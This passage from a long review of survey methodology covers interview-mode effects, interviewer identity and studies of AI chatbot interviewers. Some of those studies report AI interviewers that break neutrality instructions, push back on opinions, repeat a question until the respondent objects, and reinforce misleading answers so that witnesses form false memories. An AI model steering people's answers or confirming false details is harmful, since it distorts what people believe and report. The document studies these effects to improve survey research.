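The true share p cancels out of the ratio. A ratio of 1.3 could mean that 23% of users lie to an interviewer and nobody lies on a form. It could equally mean that 50% lie to an interviewer and 35% on a form, in which case the form still misses about a third of users. If some people falsely claim the behaviour, as a bored teenager might, the higher figure may not be the more accurate one. For the men in Cook County, the lower counts were probably more accurate.

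Researchers can check the accuracy of people's answers against records of what they did. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about both creditable and embarrassing parts of their academic history, and compared the answers with the university's records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. Those who used the web questionnaire reported more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Results for the automated telephone system fell between the two.

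Records also let researchers separate the effect of false answers from the effect of nonresponse. Suppose 30% of the graduates in a sample failed a course, but only 26% of those who agree to a telephone interview did, and only 18% of interviewees report it. The survey estimate is 12 points too low. Four of those points come from people who declined the interview, and eight from interviewees who hid the failure. Without records, a researcher comparing telephone and web answers could mistake a difference in who responded for a difference in candour.

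Kreuter and colleagues also found that whether graduates considered a question sensitive depended partly on their own record. This makes sense, since a question about failed courses threatens mainly people who have failed one. The bias in the answers therefore differs between people, although the simple equation for a reported answer assumes it is the same for everybody. An interviewer who embarrasses only the people who failed will lower the overall reported failure rate and also shrink the measured difference between strong and weak students.

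Even with private methods, people still conceal some things. Gnambs and Kaspar note that smoking rates in surveys have been up to nine percentage points lower than biological tests indicate. Tourangeau and Smith cite a comparison in which an American national survey of family growth recorded fewer than half of the abortions that clinics had counted.

### Opinions by telephone and on the web

Researchers can't check opinions against a record, but they can measure how far the presence of a listener shifts them. The largest comparison of this kind described here is Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015). Pew, an American polling organisation, randomly assigned panel members who normally answered online to either a telephone interviewer (1,494 people) or a web form (1,509 people). Across the 60 questions both groups answered, the average difference was 5.5 percentage points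 and the largest was 18.

Respondents rated politicians less harshly when speaking to an interviewer by telephone than when answering online. Among Republicans and people leaning Republican, 36% reported a "very unfavorable" view of Hillary Clinton by telephone, compared with 53% online. Among Democrats, the figures for Sarah Palin were 44% and 63%. Respondents also reported happier family lives by telephone, with 62% saying they were "very satisfied", compared with 44% online.

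A shift of a few points can reverse a survey's main finding. When Pew asked Republicans how involved the United States should be in the dispute between Israel and the Palestinians, the most common answer was "more involved" by telephone and "less involved" online.

Social desirability explains many of the gaps between formats but doesn't predict them very well. Of the 21 questions with a gap of at least seven points, 16 fit the idea that people wanted to appear contented, tolerant, neighbourly or fair-minded. Yet people reported the same level of personal happiness in both formats, and about the same amount of volunteering, although both seem as flattering as a satisfying family life. Some gaps also had other causes. When asking people to rate politicians, the web form offered a "never heard of/not sure" option that interviewers did not read aloud, which mattered for less famous names such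 as Mitch McConnell.

Ratings of politicians are the most relevant case for chatbots. A pollster who replaced telephone interviewers with a chatbot might find a sudden rise in partisan hostility. If people treat the chatbot like a web form, the rise could be as large as the 17-point difference in Republicans' ratings of Clinton, and none of it would reflect a change in belief.

### The interviewer's race and sex

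Answers to Pew's questions on discrimination suggest that people respond to who they think is listening, as well as to whether anyone is. Among white respondents, 50% told a telephone interviewer that black Americans face "a lot" of discrimination, compared with 37% online. Among black respondents, 71% said so by telephone and 86% online. These opposite differences partly cancelled out in the full sample, where the figures were 54% by telephone and 44% online.

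White respondents may have wanted to seem unprejudiced, and black respondents may have wanted to avoid sounding accusatory to a stranger who might be white. But this explanation does not fit the Hispanic respondents. When Pew Research Center asked them about discrimination against Hispanics, 61% of those interviewed by telephone reported a lot of it, compared with 41% of those who answered online. Pew varied the survey format but did not test the effect of the interviewer's race, so its data can't show whether the explanation is right.

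Older studies varied the interviewer's race directly. In 1942 the National Opinion Research Center divided about 1,000 black residents of Memphis between black and white interviewers and asked whether it was more important to concentrate on beating the Axis or to make democracy work better at home. Among those with a white interviewer, 62% chose beating the Axis, compared with 39% of those with a black interviewer. That 23-point gap is larger than any difference between telephone and web in Pew's study, although black respondents in segregated Memphis had far stronger reasons for caution than respondents to a modern opinion poll do.

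Such effects occur mainly on particular questions. Howard Schuman and Jean Converse analysed interviews with black residents of Detroit in 1968 and found that the interviewer's race mattered most for questions about militant protest and hostility towards whites. It had little influence on answers about living conditions, background or experiences of discrimination. Respondents apparently edited answers that might offend the interviewer.

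The interviewer's sex similarly affects answers to questions about men and women. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *How Can Interviewer Characteristics Skew Survey Responses?* (2025), people are more likely to endorse traditional or discriminatory views of gender when a man interviews them. In 1993, Emily Kane and Laura Macaulay reported the same tendency in the United States, where both men and women expressed more egalitarian views to female interviewers. The shifts in American surveys have generally been much smaller than the one in Memphis.

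All of these studies share a weakness. Even if researchers randomly assign respondents to interviewers, they can't randomly assign the interviewers' sex, so the men may also be older, brisker or less experienced than the women. With only a few dozen interviewers, these chance differences don't average out, for the same reason that interviewer variance is so hard to estimate.

### Between a form and a person

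Like a web form, a chatbot takes an answer without any person hearing it at the time, but it also reacts to the answer, as an interviewer would, and may do so with a human voice or a human-looking face. Long before language models, researchers began to study these features separately, using recorded and animated interviewers.

Maria Krysan and Mick Couper (2003) compared live interviewers with "virtual" ones, video recordings of black or white interviewers played on a laptop. The virtual interviewer's race still affected some answers, even though respondents knew that nobody was in the room, so a listener's physical presence cannot fully explain the effect.

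Laura Lind and colleagues (2013) tested how an interviewer's face affects disclosure. In a laboratory, they gave each of 235 people one of four interviewers: a live person, a recorded voice with no face, or one of two animated faces that differed in how much they moved. All four used the same voice, and the animated faces copied the live interviewer's movements. The researchers then compared all four on the questions where the live interviewer and the faceless voice had produced different answers. On most of these, people disclosed more to the faceless voice than to any other interviewer. Adding an animated face removed much of the increase in disclosure, even though respondents could see that they were dealing with software.

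Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had everyone speak with the same animated interviewer, but told some people that a computer ran it and others that a person was operating it from elsewhere. People who thought they were talking only to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. According to Gnambs and Kaspar's summary, people's responses depended on whether they believed a human was observing, regardless of whether one was.

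These experiments imply that people's answers depend on both the chatbot's human features and their beliefs about who will see what they say. A text chatbot that introduces itself as software should therefore get answers close to those on a web form. The answers should move closer to those given to a person as the designer adds a voice, a face and sympathetic reactions, or if respondents suspect that a researcher is following the conversation.

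Making a chatbot more humanlike may also lead people to disclose more, but less honestly. Tirumala and colleagues cite work by Jungwook Rhim and others in which people revealed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots, but with slightly more social desirability bias. Both can happen together because a person can talk at length about her drinking and still report half as many drinks as she had.

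### What people tell AI interviewers

Most evidence on language-model interviewers is people's opinions of the experience. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, human interviewers rang people a few days after an AI had surveyed them and asked how comfortable they had been discussing topics such as personal finances, crime and violence with it. Most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person. After the second wave, the interviewers reached 24 people, six of whom preferred the AI, whereas nobody had after the first.

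Those 24 people were self-selected. The AI had called 104 members of a survey panel, none of whom had opted out of automated surveys. Seventy picked up, and 29 of these hung up during the introduction, in which the AI identified itself. The people most uncomfortable with an AI caller were therefore probably the least likely to rate it. But the ratings may also be biased against the AI, because it is a little awkward to tell a human interviewer that you would have preferred a machine. Three of the researchers worked for the company that had built the system, and they call for larger studies.

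*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) used a questionnaire to ask participants about comfort, clarity and their confidence in sharing opinions with an AI. The paper concludes that the answers support claims about whether people accept the method, but not about how complete or accurate their interviews were.

People also report only moderate willingness to confide in a chatbot. *LLMs for health* (2026) asked participants how willing they would be to disclose physical and psychological problems of varying sensitivity to AI chatbots. Average willingness was 2.61, around the midpoint of the scale, and participants rated the risks of using such chatbots almost as high as the benefits. However, they were predicting their own behaviour when seeking health advice, and people often disclose more than they say they would.

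In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), fifteen students spoke with a voice-only AI interviewer about their use of AI tools, then told a human researcher how it had gone. Five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. One student, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the AI never seemed confused. But some also made less effort, including one who said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers."

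Zhang and colleagues describe this as two separate effects of removing the human listener. People have less to fear from an honest answer, but they also feel less obliged to give a full one. Two other studies show signs of this weaker obligation. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, everyone used the same chat window and knew whether the interviewer was a person or an AI. Participants used the skip button 22 times with the AI and never with a human. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, a few people gave the same reply to a whole series of questions without listening to each question in full, and the researchers wondered whether they would have been too embarrassed to do that with a person.

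A skipped question is hard to interpret. The respondent may have felt free to protect her privacy, in which case using the AI probably prevented a false answer, but it is just as possible that she couldn't be bothered to answer.

An AI interviewer may also reveal an opinion. The one in the students' interviews often praised or agreed with answers, and once said that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". Respondents learn from such remarks what the interviewer seems to think, and people use that same information when they edit their answers for a human listener.

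### Privacy after the interview

Respondents who feel unobserved may reveal more than they want on record. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject many have something to hide about. One group's answers went straight to the researchers. A second group could edit the transcript first. For a third group, a language model highlighted names, places, dates and other identifying details and suggested a vaguer wording for each, such as "local school district" for the name of the district.

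People who edited without help removed almost nothing. Their final transcripts contained 2.6% more identifying details than before, because some people added information. People who received suggestions cut such details by 41%. Their final messages contained 0.107 identifying details on average, compared with 0.247 in the group that could not edit. The groups' answers did not differ significantly in rated relevance, clarity or specificity.

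The groups also reported similar comfort, and the two editing groups felt equally in control of their privacy, even though one had protected it far better than the other. This is another reason to be wary of using comfort ratings as evidence of what people disclose.

Li and colleagues found that many people will remove identifying details when a program points them out, which suggests that they had not thought about those details while typing. Li and colleagues regard their results as confirming a broader claim, that people overshare with chatbots. But everyone in the study spoke with a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have given fewer details to a person or on a form.

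The identifying details also matter for candour. Li and colleagues point out that AI agents with web search have made it easier to work out who gave an anonymous interview. Computer questionnaires gained their reputation for honest answers in surveys that promised anonymity. If respondents doubt that promise, they may edit their answers for an imagined future reader, even when no interviewer is present.

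### Voices and faces as experiments

With AI, researchers can vary an interviewer's apparent identity while keeping everything else the same, which studies of human interviewers never fully achieved. If male and female human callers get different results, the cause could be their voices or the arguments they choose. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study from Brigham Young University, 4,300 people each had a telephone conversation with an AI that tried to change their mind about a political topic. The AI worked from the same instructions every time, and the researchers randomly gave it a male or a female voice.

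Overall, the male and female voices were equally persuasive. But taking a position at odds with gender stereotypes made the female voices less persuasive, and not the male ones. People evidently apply expectations about women to a synthetic voice. They might also express more egalitarian opinions to a female-sounding AI interviewer, but the experiment doesn't show this, because it measured how far people's views moved towards the caller's position and had no questions designed to detect answers tailored to the caller's sex.

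In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) put 215 people through a mock job interview with a realistic AI avatar that appeared black or white and male or female, then rejected all of them with the same message. People whose avatar was of another race perceived more ethnic bias. Perceived fairness was lower when the avatar shared only the participant's race or only their gender than when it shared both or neither. Trust in the interviewer was high in every group.

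The finding about ethnic bias fits the older research on race, since the avatar's appearance affected people who were all using the same kind of software. The finding about fairness has no obvious explanation and would need to be replicated before anyone designed an interviewer around it. Lau and colleagues asked people to judge the interview. Their study, like the telephone experiment, did not measure candour, so it does not show whether the avatar's race or sex changed what people said about themselves.

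A simple, direct test of whether the sex of an AI interviewer's voice affects answers would be to give the interviewer several male and female voices, assign them at random and ask everyone the same questions about gender roles. With only one voice of each sex, a difference in answers might come from people disliking a particular voice. Tirumala and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet tried matching an AI interviewer's voice to the respondent, though they thought it might have effects similar to changing a human interviewer.

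### The missing record check

No large study appears to have compared what people tell a language-model interviewer with records of what they did. The case that people are more candid with AI therefore rests on studies of web forms, recorded voices and animated characters, and on comfort ratings from small groups. That case is reasonable for a plain text chatbot, which has much in common with a web form, but weaker for an AI with a warm voice and weaker still for one with a face.

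The design that Kreuter and colleagues used could fill the gap with little change. A university could randomly assign its graduates to a human telephone interviewer, an AI voice, a text chatbot or a web form, ask them all whether they had ever failed a course, and check their answers against its records. If 30% of those who had failed denied it to a human interviewer and 20% denied it to the AI, the researchers would need about 290 people with a failed course in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one graduate in four has failed a course, that means interviewing about 1,160 people per group, or about 4,600 in all. Samples of 15, 24 or 41 people were too small to detect such a difference. An AI interviewer can make thousands of calls at little extra cost, so the main expense would be the human interviewers needed for comparison.

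## Follow-up questions and how an AI interview changes later answers

Unlike a web form, an AI interviewer can ask a respondent what she meant or why she holds a view, and explaining herself may affect her next answer. Survey researchers call these follow-up questions probes and have long disagreed about how freely interviewers should use them.

In standardized interviewing, the interviewer reads each question to everyone as written. If an answer is unclear, she repeats the question or asks a neutral one, such as "Could you tell me more about that?" In conversational interviewing, she may also explain what a question means and check that she has understood the answer. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on the conversational style. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad found in 1997 that conversational interviewing reduced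 misunderstandings, and Brady West and colleagues found in 2018 that it improved answers about income and other topics without adding much variation between interviewers. But it requires trained interviewers, which makes it expensive in large surveys.

Even a polite, sensible follow-up can influence later answers. Suppose a respondent says that tariffs are "somewhat good" because they protect factory jobs. If the interviewer replies, "So jobs matter more to you than prices?", the question suggests an answer, and agreeing is easier than working out a different one. "What would tariffs do to the prices you pay?" leaves the answer open but draws her attention to prices. A plain "Why?" neither suggests an answer nor raises a new topic, but it keeps her thinking about jobs for longer than she otherwise would.

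In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built an open-source AI interviewer and made non-directive follow-ups its most important principle. Respondents raise the topics themselves, and the AI makes sure each point is clear. They argue that it can elicit people's concerns without priming them, because it asks no leading questions. They also suggest that follow-ups might help respondents "refine and clarify their own thoughts". If so, people who answer an opinion question after the interview will have thought harder about the issue than most poll respondents, and may answer differently even though no question led them.

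### The Ohio State and Houston experiment

Austin and colleagues, most of them at Ohio State University and the University of Houston, tested this in December 2024. They recruited 2,243 Americans online, paid each of them $3, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Every group covered immigration first, then tariffs. The immigration question asked whether people agreed that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally "if certain requirements are met".

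| Group | What people did on each issue |
|---|---|
| Closed only | Answered a seven-option question |
| Fixed follow-up | Answered the question, then typed a reply to "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| AI follow-up | Answered the question, then had an AI interview about it |
| AI first | Had the AI interview, then answered the question |
| AI only | Had the AI interview without the question |

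The AI interviewer could ask up to three follow-ups per issue. Its instructions were to look for specific reasons, ask one thing at a time and avoid leading questions, but also to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments. Afterwards, everyone answered some questions about their politics and personality, and then the two opinion questions at the end of the survey. The researchers could therefore compare first answers between groups and see who gave a different answer a few minutes later.

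The AI interviews more than doubled the total number of words people gave, adding about 70 on immigration and 57 on tariffs to what they had typed in reply to the fixed question. People also gave more reasons, on average 0.75 more on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

The AI-first group was 0.35 points (about 0.18 SD) more favourable to legal status than the other groups that answered the question, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.57 points. There was no such shift on tariffs, though that comparison is slightly harder to interpret because the AI follow-up group had already discussed immigration with the AI before the tariff question.

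About 60 people have no recorded first answer on immigration, possibly because of a technical fault with the "next" button. These missing answers could bias the comparison if they came mostly from one group. But even if all 60 people were in the AI-first group, they would have to be about 2.4 points less favourable than the rest of that group to produce the whole difference. The shift also did not clearly depend on the type of person. Austin and colleagues ran 588 comparisons to see whether any of their effects varied with personality, party or other characteristics, and 22 gave an interval that excluded zero, fewer than the 29 or so expected by chance.

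The groups that answered first and explained afterwards show how follow-ups affect an answer people have already given. The table compares these groups with the closed-only group, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Extremity" is an answer's distance from the midpoint of the scale.

| Change between first and final answer | Fixed follow-up | AI follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share who changed, immigration | +6 points (2 to 11) | +13 points (9 to 18) |
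| Share who changed, tariffs | +3 points (−1 to 7) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Extremity, immigration | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Extremity, tariffs | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | +0.045 (0.02 to 0.09) |

The changes in extremity are tiny on a seven-point scale, but not small relative to the number of people who changed their answers. On immigration, 13 more people in every 100 changed their answer after an AI interview. If each of them moved one step, the average increase in extremity of 0.064 means that about ten moved away from the midpoint and three towards it.

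Before the fieldwork, Austin and colleagues expected roughly the opposite, that people who explained their views would give steadier and less extreme answers. They registered these as loose expectations for an exploratory study, so the results need a replication. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) says the AI interview "actively shaped the opinions it was measuring". The data don't support a claim that strong, since they show only that some people chose a different answer.

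### How much comes from giving reasons

The fixed "why?" question, which involves no AI, moved answers in the same direction. On immigration, it produced nearly half as many extra changes as the AI interview and made answers more extreme by almost as much.

The AI interview probably changed more answers than a single "why?" did. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference in changed answers at 7 points on immigration and 5 on tariffs, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. The intervals for the two kinds of follow-up overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the effects is clear. The differences in extremity, 0.007 and 0.021, are well within the margin of error.

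The additional changes may not come from anything specific to AI. The AI could ask three follow-ups where the fixed version had one, and three fixed questions might have just as much effect. Time may also matter, because people are less likely to remember and repeat a choice they made longer ago. The typical survey took about 12 minutes with AI follow-ups, 9 with fixed ones and 7 with none. A placebo conversation, in which people chat with the AI about something unrelated for the same length of time, would show how much the delay contributes.

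Open-ended probes can have similar effects in ordinary web surveys. Barari and colleagues cite work by Patricia Hadler (2025) in which such probes led slightly more people to change their earlier answers, although such changes remained rare.

*Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025) studied the effect of giving reasons on its own. In a British survey, some people gave reasons before stating their opinions on six political issues, and others only stated their opinions. In theory, people who introspect may consider a different set of reasons, which should make their opinions more ideologically consistent and less polarized. Blumenau found that giving reasons had very limited effects on consistency between issues, the stability of people's answers, and polarization.

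This fits the small effects of the fixed "why?" in the American experiment. It is less informative about the 0.35-point shift on immigration, because an average can move while consistency, stability and polarization stay the same. Austin and colleagues, who cite Blumenau's result, suggest that an interviewer who adapts to each answer may prompt more deliberation than an ordinary request for reasons.

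The immigration shift may also have come from a sentence that only the AI-first group read before the opinion question. It began "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through" and asked for a summary of their thoughts. Some people may have taken this as a cue to choose whatever sounded most considered, which would be a demand effect. The same sentence preceded the tariff question, where answers did not move, so it can't simply push people towards the more favourable options. But the immigration statement proposes letting people stay on conditions, which may sound like the moderate position. Removing the sentence for half of an AI-first group would show how much it affects answers.

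The wording of the immigration statement may also explain why only the answers about immigration changed. The statement includes the clause "if certain requirements are met", which a person filling in a form can easily skim past. In the AI follow-up group, 49% of those who supported legal status mentioned the lack of a criminal record. Someone who has just told an interviewer which requirements she would insist on may read the statement with those requirements in mind and find it easier to accept. The tariff question has no such clause. If this explanation is right, the interview changed how people understood the question, much as a block of inflation questions changed what people thought the Monetary Control Bill was.

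These findings don't show that the answer on the plain form is the true one. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed answer options can also suggest ideas to people. Still, a pollster who wants to compare this year's results with last year's needs to ask the opinion question at the same point in both surveys, which in practice means before any AI interview on that topic.

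### Why neutral questions might push people outwards

The small move towards the extremes fits poorly with the theory that people answer by averaging a sample of considerations, because a bigger sample should usually give a more moderate average. If the respondent for whom 80% of considerations favour tariffs answers from only one, her answer will be entirely for or against them. If she draws five independently, all five will agree only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.33), and otherwise her answer should be more mixed.

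That calculation assumes that each consideration comes to mind independently of the last. This is unlikely when the interviewer asks about whatever the respondent has just said. If the respondent begins with factory jobs, she may spend three follow-ups on them and never get to prices. Her sample of considerations is then larger but more one-sided. An interviewer that agrees with her could add to the effect.

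People's considerations can be very one-sided, as Wuttke and colleagues found when their AI interviewer asked 571 people in Germany about migration. The researchers divided the transcripts into about 16,000 short segments by topic. Humanitarian concerns made up 12% of the segments from supporters of Die Linke, a left-wing party, but only 1% of those from supporters of the far-right AfD. Follow-up questions about what an AfD supporter has already said will therefore seldom lead to humanitarian arguments.

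Austin and colleagues also found that whether people answered the question before or after the AI interview affected which reasons they gave. Tariff supporters who answered the question first were more likely to mention domestic production, while those who began with the interview were more likely to mention protecting jobs. Of the 41 reasons the researchers compared, about nine differed clearly between the two orders, whereas chance would produce about two.

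People without a settled opinion may contribute to the pattern in a different way. When asked the fixed "why?", those who were neutral on tariffs often replied that they did not know enough to say. Such people gave the AI interviewer more definite positions. If a neutral respondent develops a leaning during an interview and reports it at the end, the analysis counts her move away from the midpoint as greater extremity. Calling this polarization would be misleading, since she had no firm view to begin with.

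Researchers could test these explanations by varying the follow-ups. One version of the AI could ask only about reasons the respondent has mentioned, and another could ask each time whether the respondent sees any reason to think otherwise. If one-sided retrieval causes the outward movement, the second version should reduce or reverse it.

### Checking what the AI interviewers asked

Austin and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for places where the interviewer broke its instructions, and they checked samples of GPT-4o's judgments by hand. The interviewer broke its instructions in about half of the interviews. More than 95% of these violations were double-barrelled questions, which ask two things at once, such as "Why do you think that, and could anything change your mind?" Slightly more than 60% of the people who were asked one answered both halves. This happened partly because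 the instructions listed many things to cover in three questions.

Bias was less common. GPT-4o flagged the AI for correcting the respondent in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against an opinion in about 5%. These figures may be too high, since many of the pushback flags were for requests for examples or further detail. Four participants complained of bias or pushback, but the researchers found nothing in the transcripts to explain these complaints.

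Pushback is too rare to explain the shift on immigration. If only the 5% of people who received it had changed their answers, each would have had to move seven points on a scale where the largest possible move is six.

Checks like these catch broken rules, but an interviewer can influence people without breaking any. The AI's instructions were to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments. Asking about this may lead one person to think of objections and another to hold their view more firmly.

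*InterviewPlayground*, which compared AI interviewers with both human and simulated participants, counts leading questions, defined as remarks that suggest a desired answer, embed an assumption or steer the participant. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the transcript in ten-turn excerpts and judges whether each of the interviewer's remarks is leading.

Three people with experience in qualitative research rated 100 of the same excerpts. They agreed with one another moderately well on leading questions and four similar measures, with scores between 0.62 and 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's ratings agreed with their median rating about as well (0.60 to 0.80). Counts from simulated interviews correlated strongly with counts from interviews with people.

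A count of leading questions does not measure their effect. One leading question just before the key item could matter more than five on another subject. A count also misses the pressure of repeating a question that looks neutral on its own. One participant told an AI interviewer, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question", and repeated that the answer was no. A more compliant person might have concluded that "no" was the wrong answer.

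Respondents' own ratings are even weaker evidence. Wuttke and colleagues instructed their AI interviewer to stay neutral and avoid steering people. Respondents rated its impartiality above the midpoint of the scale, and fewer than 1% reported anything offensive or inappropriate. But leading questions may work best on people who don't notice them, so these ratings can't rule out influence.

The same study compared typed with spoken interviews. People who spoke produced 609 words on average, compared with 300 for those who typed, although typical interviews in both formats took about ten minutes. If explaining themselves at length changes people's later answers, spoken interviews could change them more. The study can't test this, because everyone had the AI interview before answering the standard questions on migration. The voice and text systems also ran on different models, and only 571 of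 the 1,039 people assigned to a format remained in the analysis. Some were missing because the researchers could not match their interview and survey records, and dropout was highest among people who had to use voice.

The amount of probing depends heavily on the setup. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with instructions written for GPT-4o, it asked so many follow-ups that interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. In the student experiment by Guven and colleagues, seven of the 20 AI interviews reached 44 questions, the most the interview guide allowed. Researchers should limit follow-ups and report how many follow-ups people received, particularly if a company could update the model during the survey.

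### When the AI asks "Is that correct?"

A chatbot can also use a follow-up to check its interpretation of an answer. Barari and colleagues at the research organisation NORC tested this in July 2024 with about 1,800 Americans. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, people's main source of news and their occupation. One group got no follow-ups. A second group answered in their own words, and the chatbot then assigned each answer to a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. If someone wrote "groceries too expensive", for example, it might ask whether they meant the cost of living. A third group got follow-ups that asked for more detail or a clearer answer.

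The people in the second group nearly always said yes. Three human coders then judged a sample of 100 answers to each question and agreed with the chatbot much less often. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many wrong labels people accepted, assuming that the coders were always right and that people accepted every correct label.

| Question | Respondents said the label was right | Coders said the label was right | Implied share of wrong labels accepted |
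|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% | 80% |
| Economy, good or bad | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Economy, reason | 96% | 67% | 88% |
| Main news source | 93% | 61% | 82% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% | 64% |

The coders were surely wrong some of the time, since they saw only a few words, while each respondent knew what she meant. The last column therefore probably overstates acquiescence. But Barari and colleagues found another sign of it. The coders judged that 10% to 40% of answers fitted none of the categories, whereas respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time. Respondents may have said yes because it was polite and the quickest way to reach the next question.

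Wrong labels seem to do limited damage to estimates for common categories. The overall distribution of answers was similar whether people chose from a list or confirmed the chatbot's label, and those who rejected a label often picked a related one. Estimates for rare categories are more easily distorted. Suppose 2% of people have been burgled in the past year, and a chatbot wrongly applies this label to another 3%. If 80% of those mislabeled people accept it, the survey's estimate will be 4.4%, more than twice the true rate.

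Researchers could measure acquiescence directly by having the chatbot propose a wrong category to a small random share of respondents and counting how many accept it. Barari and colleagues suggest reducing it by replacing the yes-or-no question with a list of categories in which the chatbot's choice is the default or suggested option. People who don't much care can also accept a default, so a list without one would be safer.

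In the third group, requests for more detail made answers more specific and better explained. Most of the added words were ones other respondents had also used, which suggests people elaborated on their first thought more than they raised new ones. Austin and colleagues did find additional reasons, but their AI interviewer could ask three follow-ups, while NORC's could ask only one and ran on a much older model. The first request for detail also raised the dropout rate by two or three percentage points, which could shift a survey's results even if nobody changed an answer.

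### Leading questions and false memories

When a leading question is about an event, researchers can check the answer against what happened. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the verb "hit". A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass, which the film did not show. Of the students who had read "smashed into", 32% said they had seen some, compared with 14% of those who had read "hit" and 12% of a group that was not asked about speed.

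For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Most of them then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. One question implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. Some people filled in a form, some answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and some answered a chatbot that ran on a language model and reinforced their answers. A control group was not asked these questions.

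People who used the language-model chatbot formed false memories on 36.4% of the misleading questions, or about 1.8 out of five per person. That was more than three times the rate in the control group and 1.7 times the rate among people who used the form. A week later, the chatbot users had no fewer false memories and were still more confident in them than the control group was in theirs.

The comparison with the form is the most informative because both groups faced the same misleading questions, so the difference must come from the conversation. The chatbot's reinforcement is the most likely cause. Someone who accepts the car and is then told that this detail is correct has both the question and the confirmation as reasons to remember a car.

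The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, so their results show how strongly an AI interviewer can affect memory, not how often an ordinary one does. An ordinary one could still ask a misleading question by accident. Barari and colleagues found only two off-topic probes in their study, but a follow-up that stays on topic and gets one detail wrong is much harder to spot. If a voice system transcribes "the man ran off" as "the men ran off", it may then ask what the men were wearing. The transcript would contain the same mistake, so a later check against it would find nothing wrong with the question.

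## Telling a changed answer from a changed belief

Researchers could check memories of the robbery against the video, but they have no such check for opinions. Suppose a respondent rates higher tariffs 4 out of 7, discusses them with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then rates them 6. She may have changed her mind, or she may think it rude to hear someone out and not move toward their view. She may guess that the researchers are hoping for a change (a demand effect), or want her rating to match something she said in the chat. The chat may also have left her thinking about factory jobs, with an effect on her rating that fades within an hour. Another respondent may change his mind but remember answering 4 and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real change.

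### How far people go to please researchers

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured demand effects by deliberately creating them. About 19,000 people took part online in 11 standard tasks, most of them economic games such as dividing money with a stranger. Some participants read a weak hint that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to give (or invest, or work) more than they normally would. Others read the same hint with "less" in place of "more". The strong versions told people, "You will do us a favor" by giving more or by giving less.

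The gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 SD with the weak hint and 0.6 SD with the strong one. With the weak hint, the gap ranged from about zero for an unpaid typing task to 0.29 SD for people deciding how much of a stranger's money to return. Each gap combines the effects of a hint to do more and a hint to do less, so if people respond equally to both, a single weak hint moves the average by only about 0.065 SD.

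De Quidt and colleagues use the hints to put limits on a treatment effect. If T is the average in the treated group, C is the average in the comparison group, and the signs show which hint each group received, then

**highest plausible effect = T₊ − C₋**

**lowest plausible effect = T₋ − C₊**

In the typing task, for example, paying people by results raised their effort by 0.67 to 0.75 SD with weak hints and by 0.23 to 1.21 SD with strong ones. The method assumes that a hint influences people more than their own guesses would.

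The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the immigration result from the Ohio State and Houston experiment, in which people who had an AI interview first were about 0.18 SD more favourable to legal status. If weak hints had their average effect in both groups, the true effect would lie between 0.05 and 0.31 SD, so a modest demand effect could explain much of the shift but not all of it. A demand effect as large as that from strong hints could explain the whole shift. These estimates of how much hints matter come mostly from games played for money, though, and people may be more willing to please a researcher when they are only giving an opinion.

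In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known survey experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, people said whether they would support using force against a country developing nuclear weapons. The hypothesis was that they would be less willing if the country was a democracy. Knowing the hypothesis did not make people more likely to confirm it in any of the experiments. They then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, this increased the effect in the nuclear weapons experiment by 14 percentage points. The offer had no detectable effect in samples from a commercial survey company.

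One reason may be that people weren't paying attention. Many could not pick the hypothesis out of a short list a few minutes after reading it. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) reports Gaurav Sood's view that inattention is the whole explanation. If he is right, the result is less reassuring for chatbot studies, because someone who has typed replies for ten minutes has probably noticed what the conversation was about.

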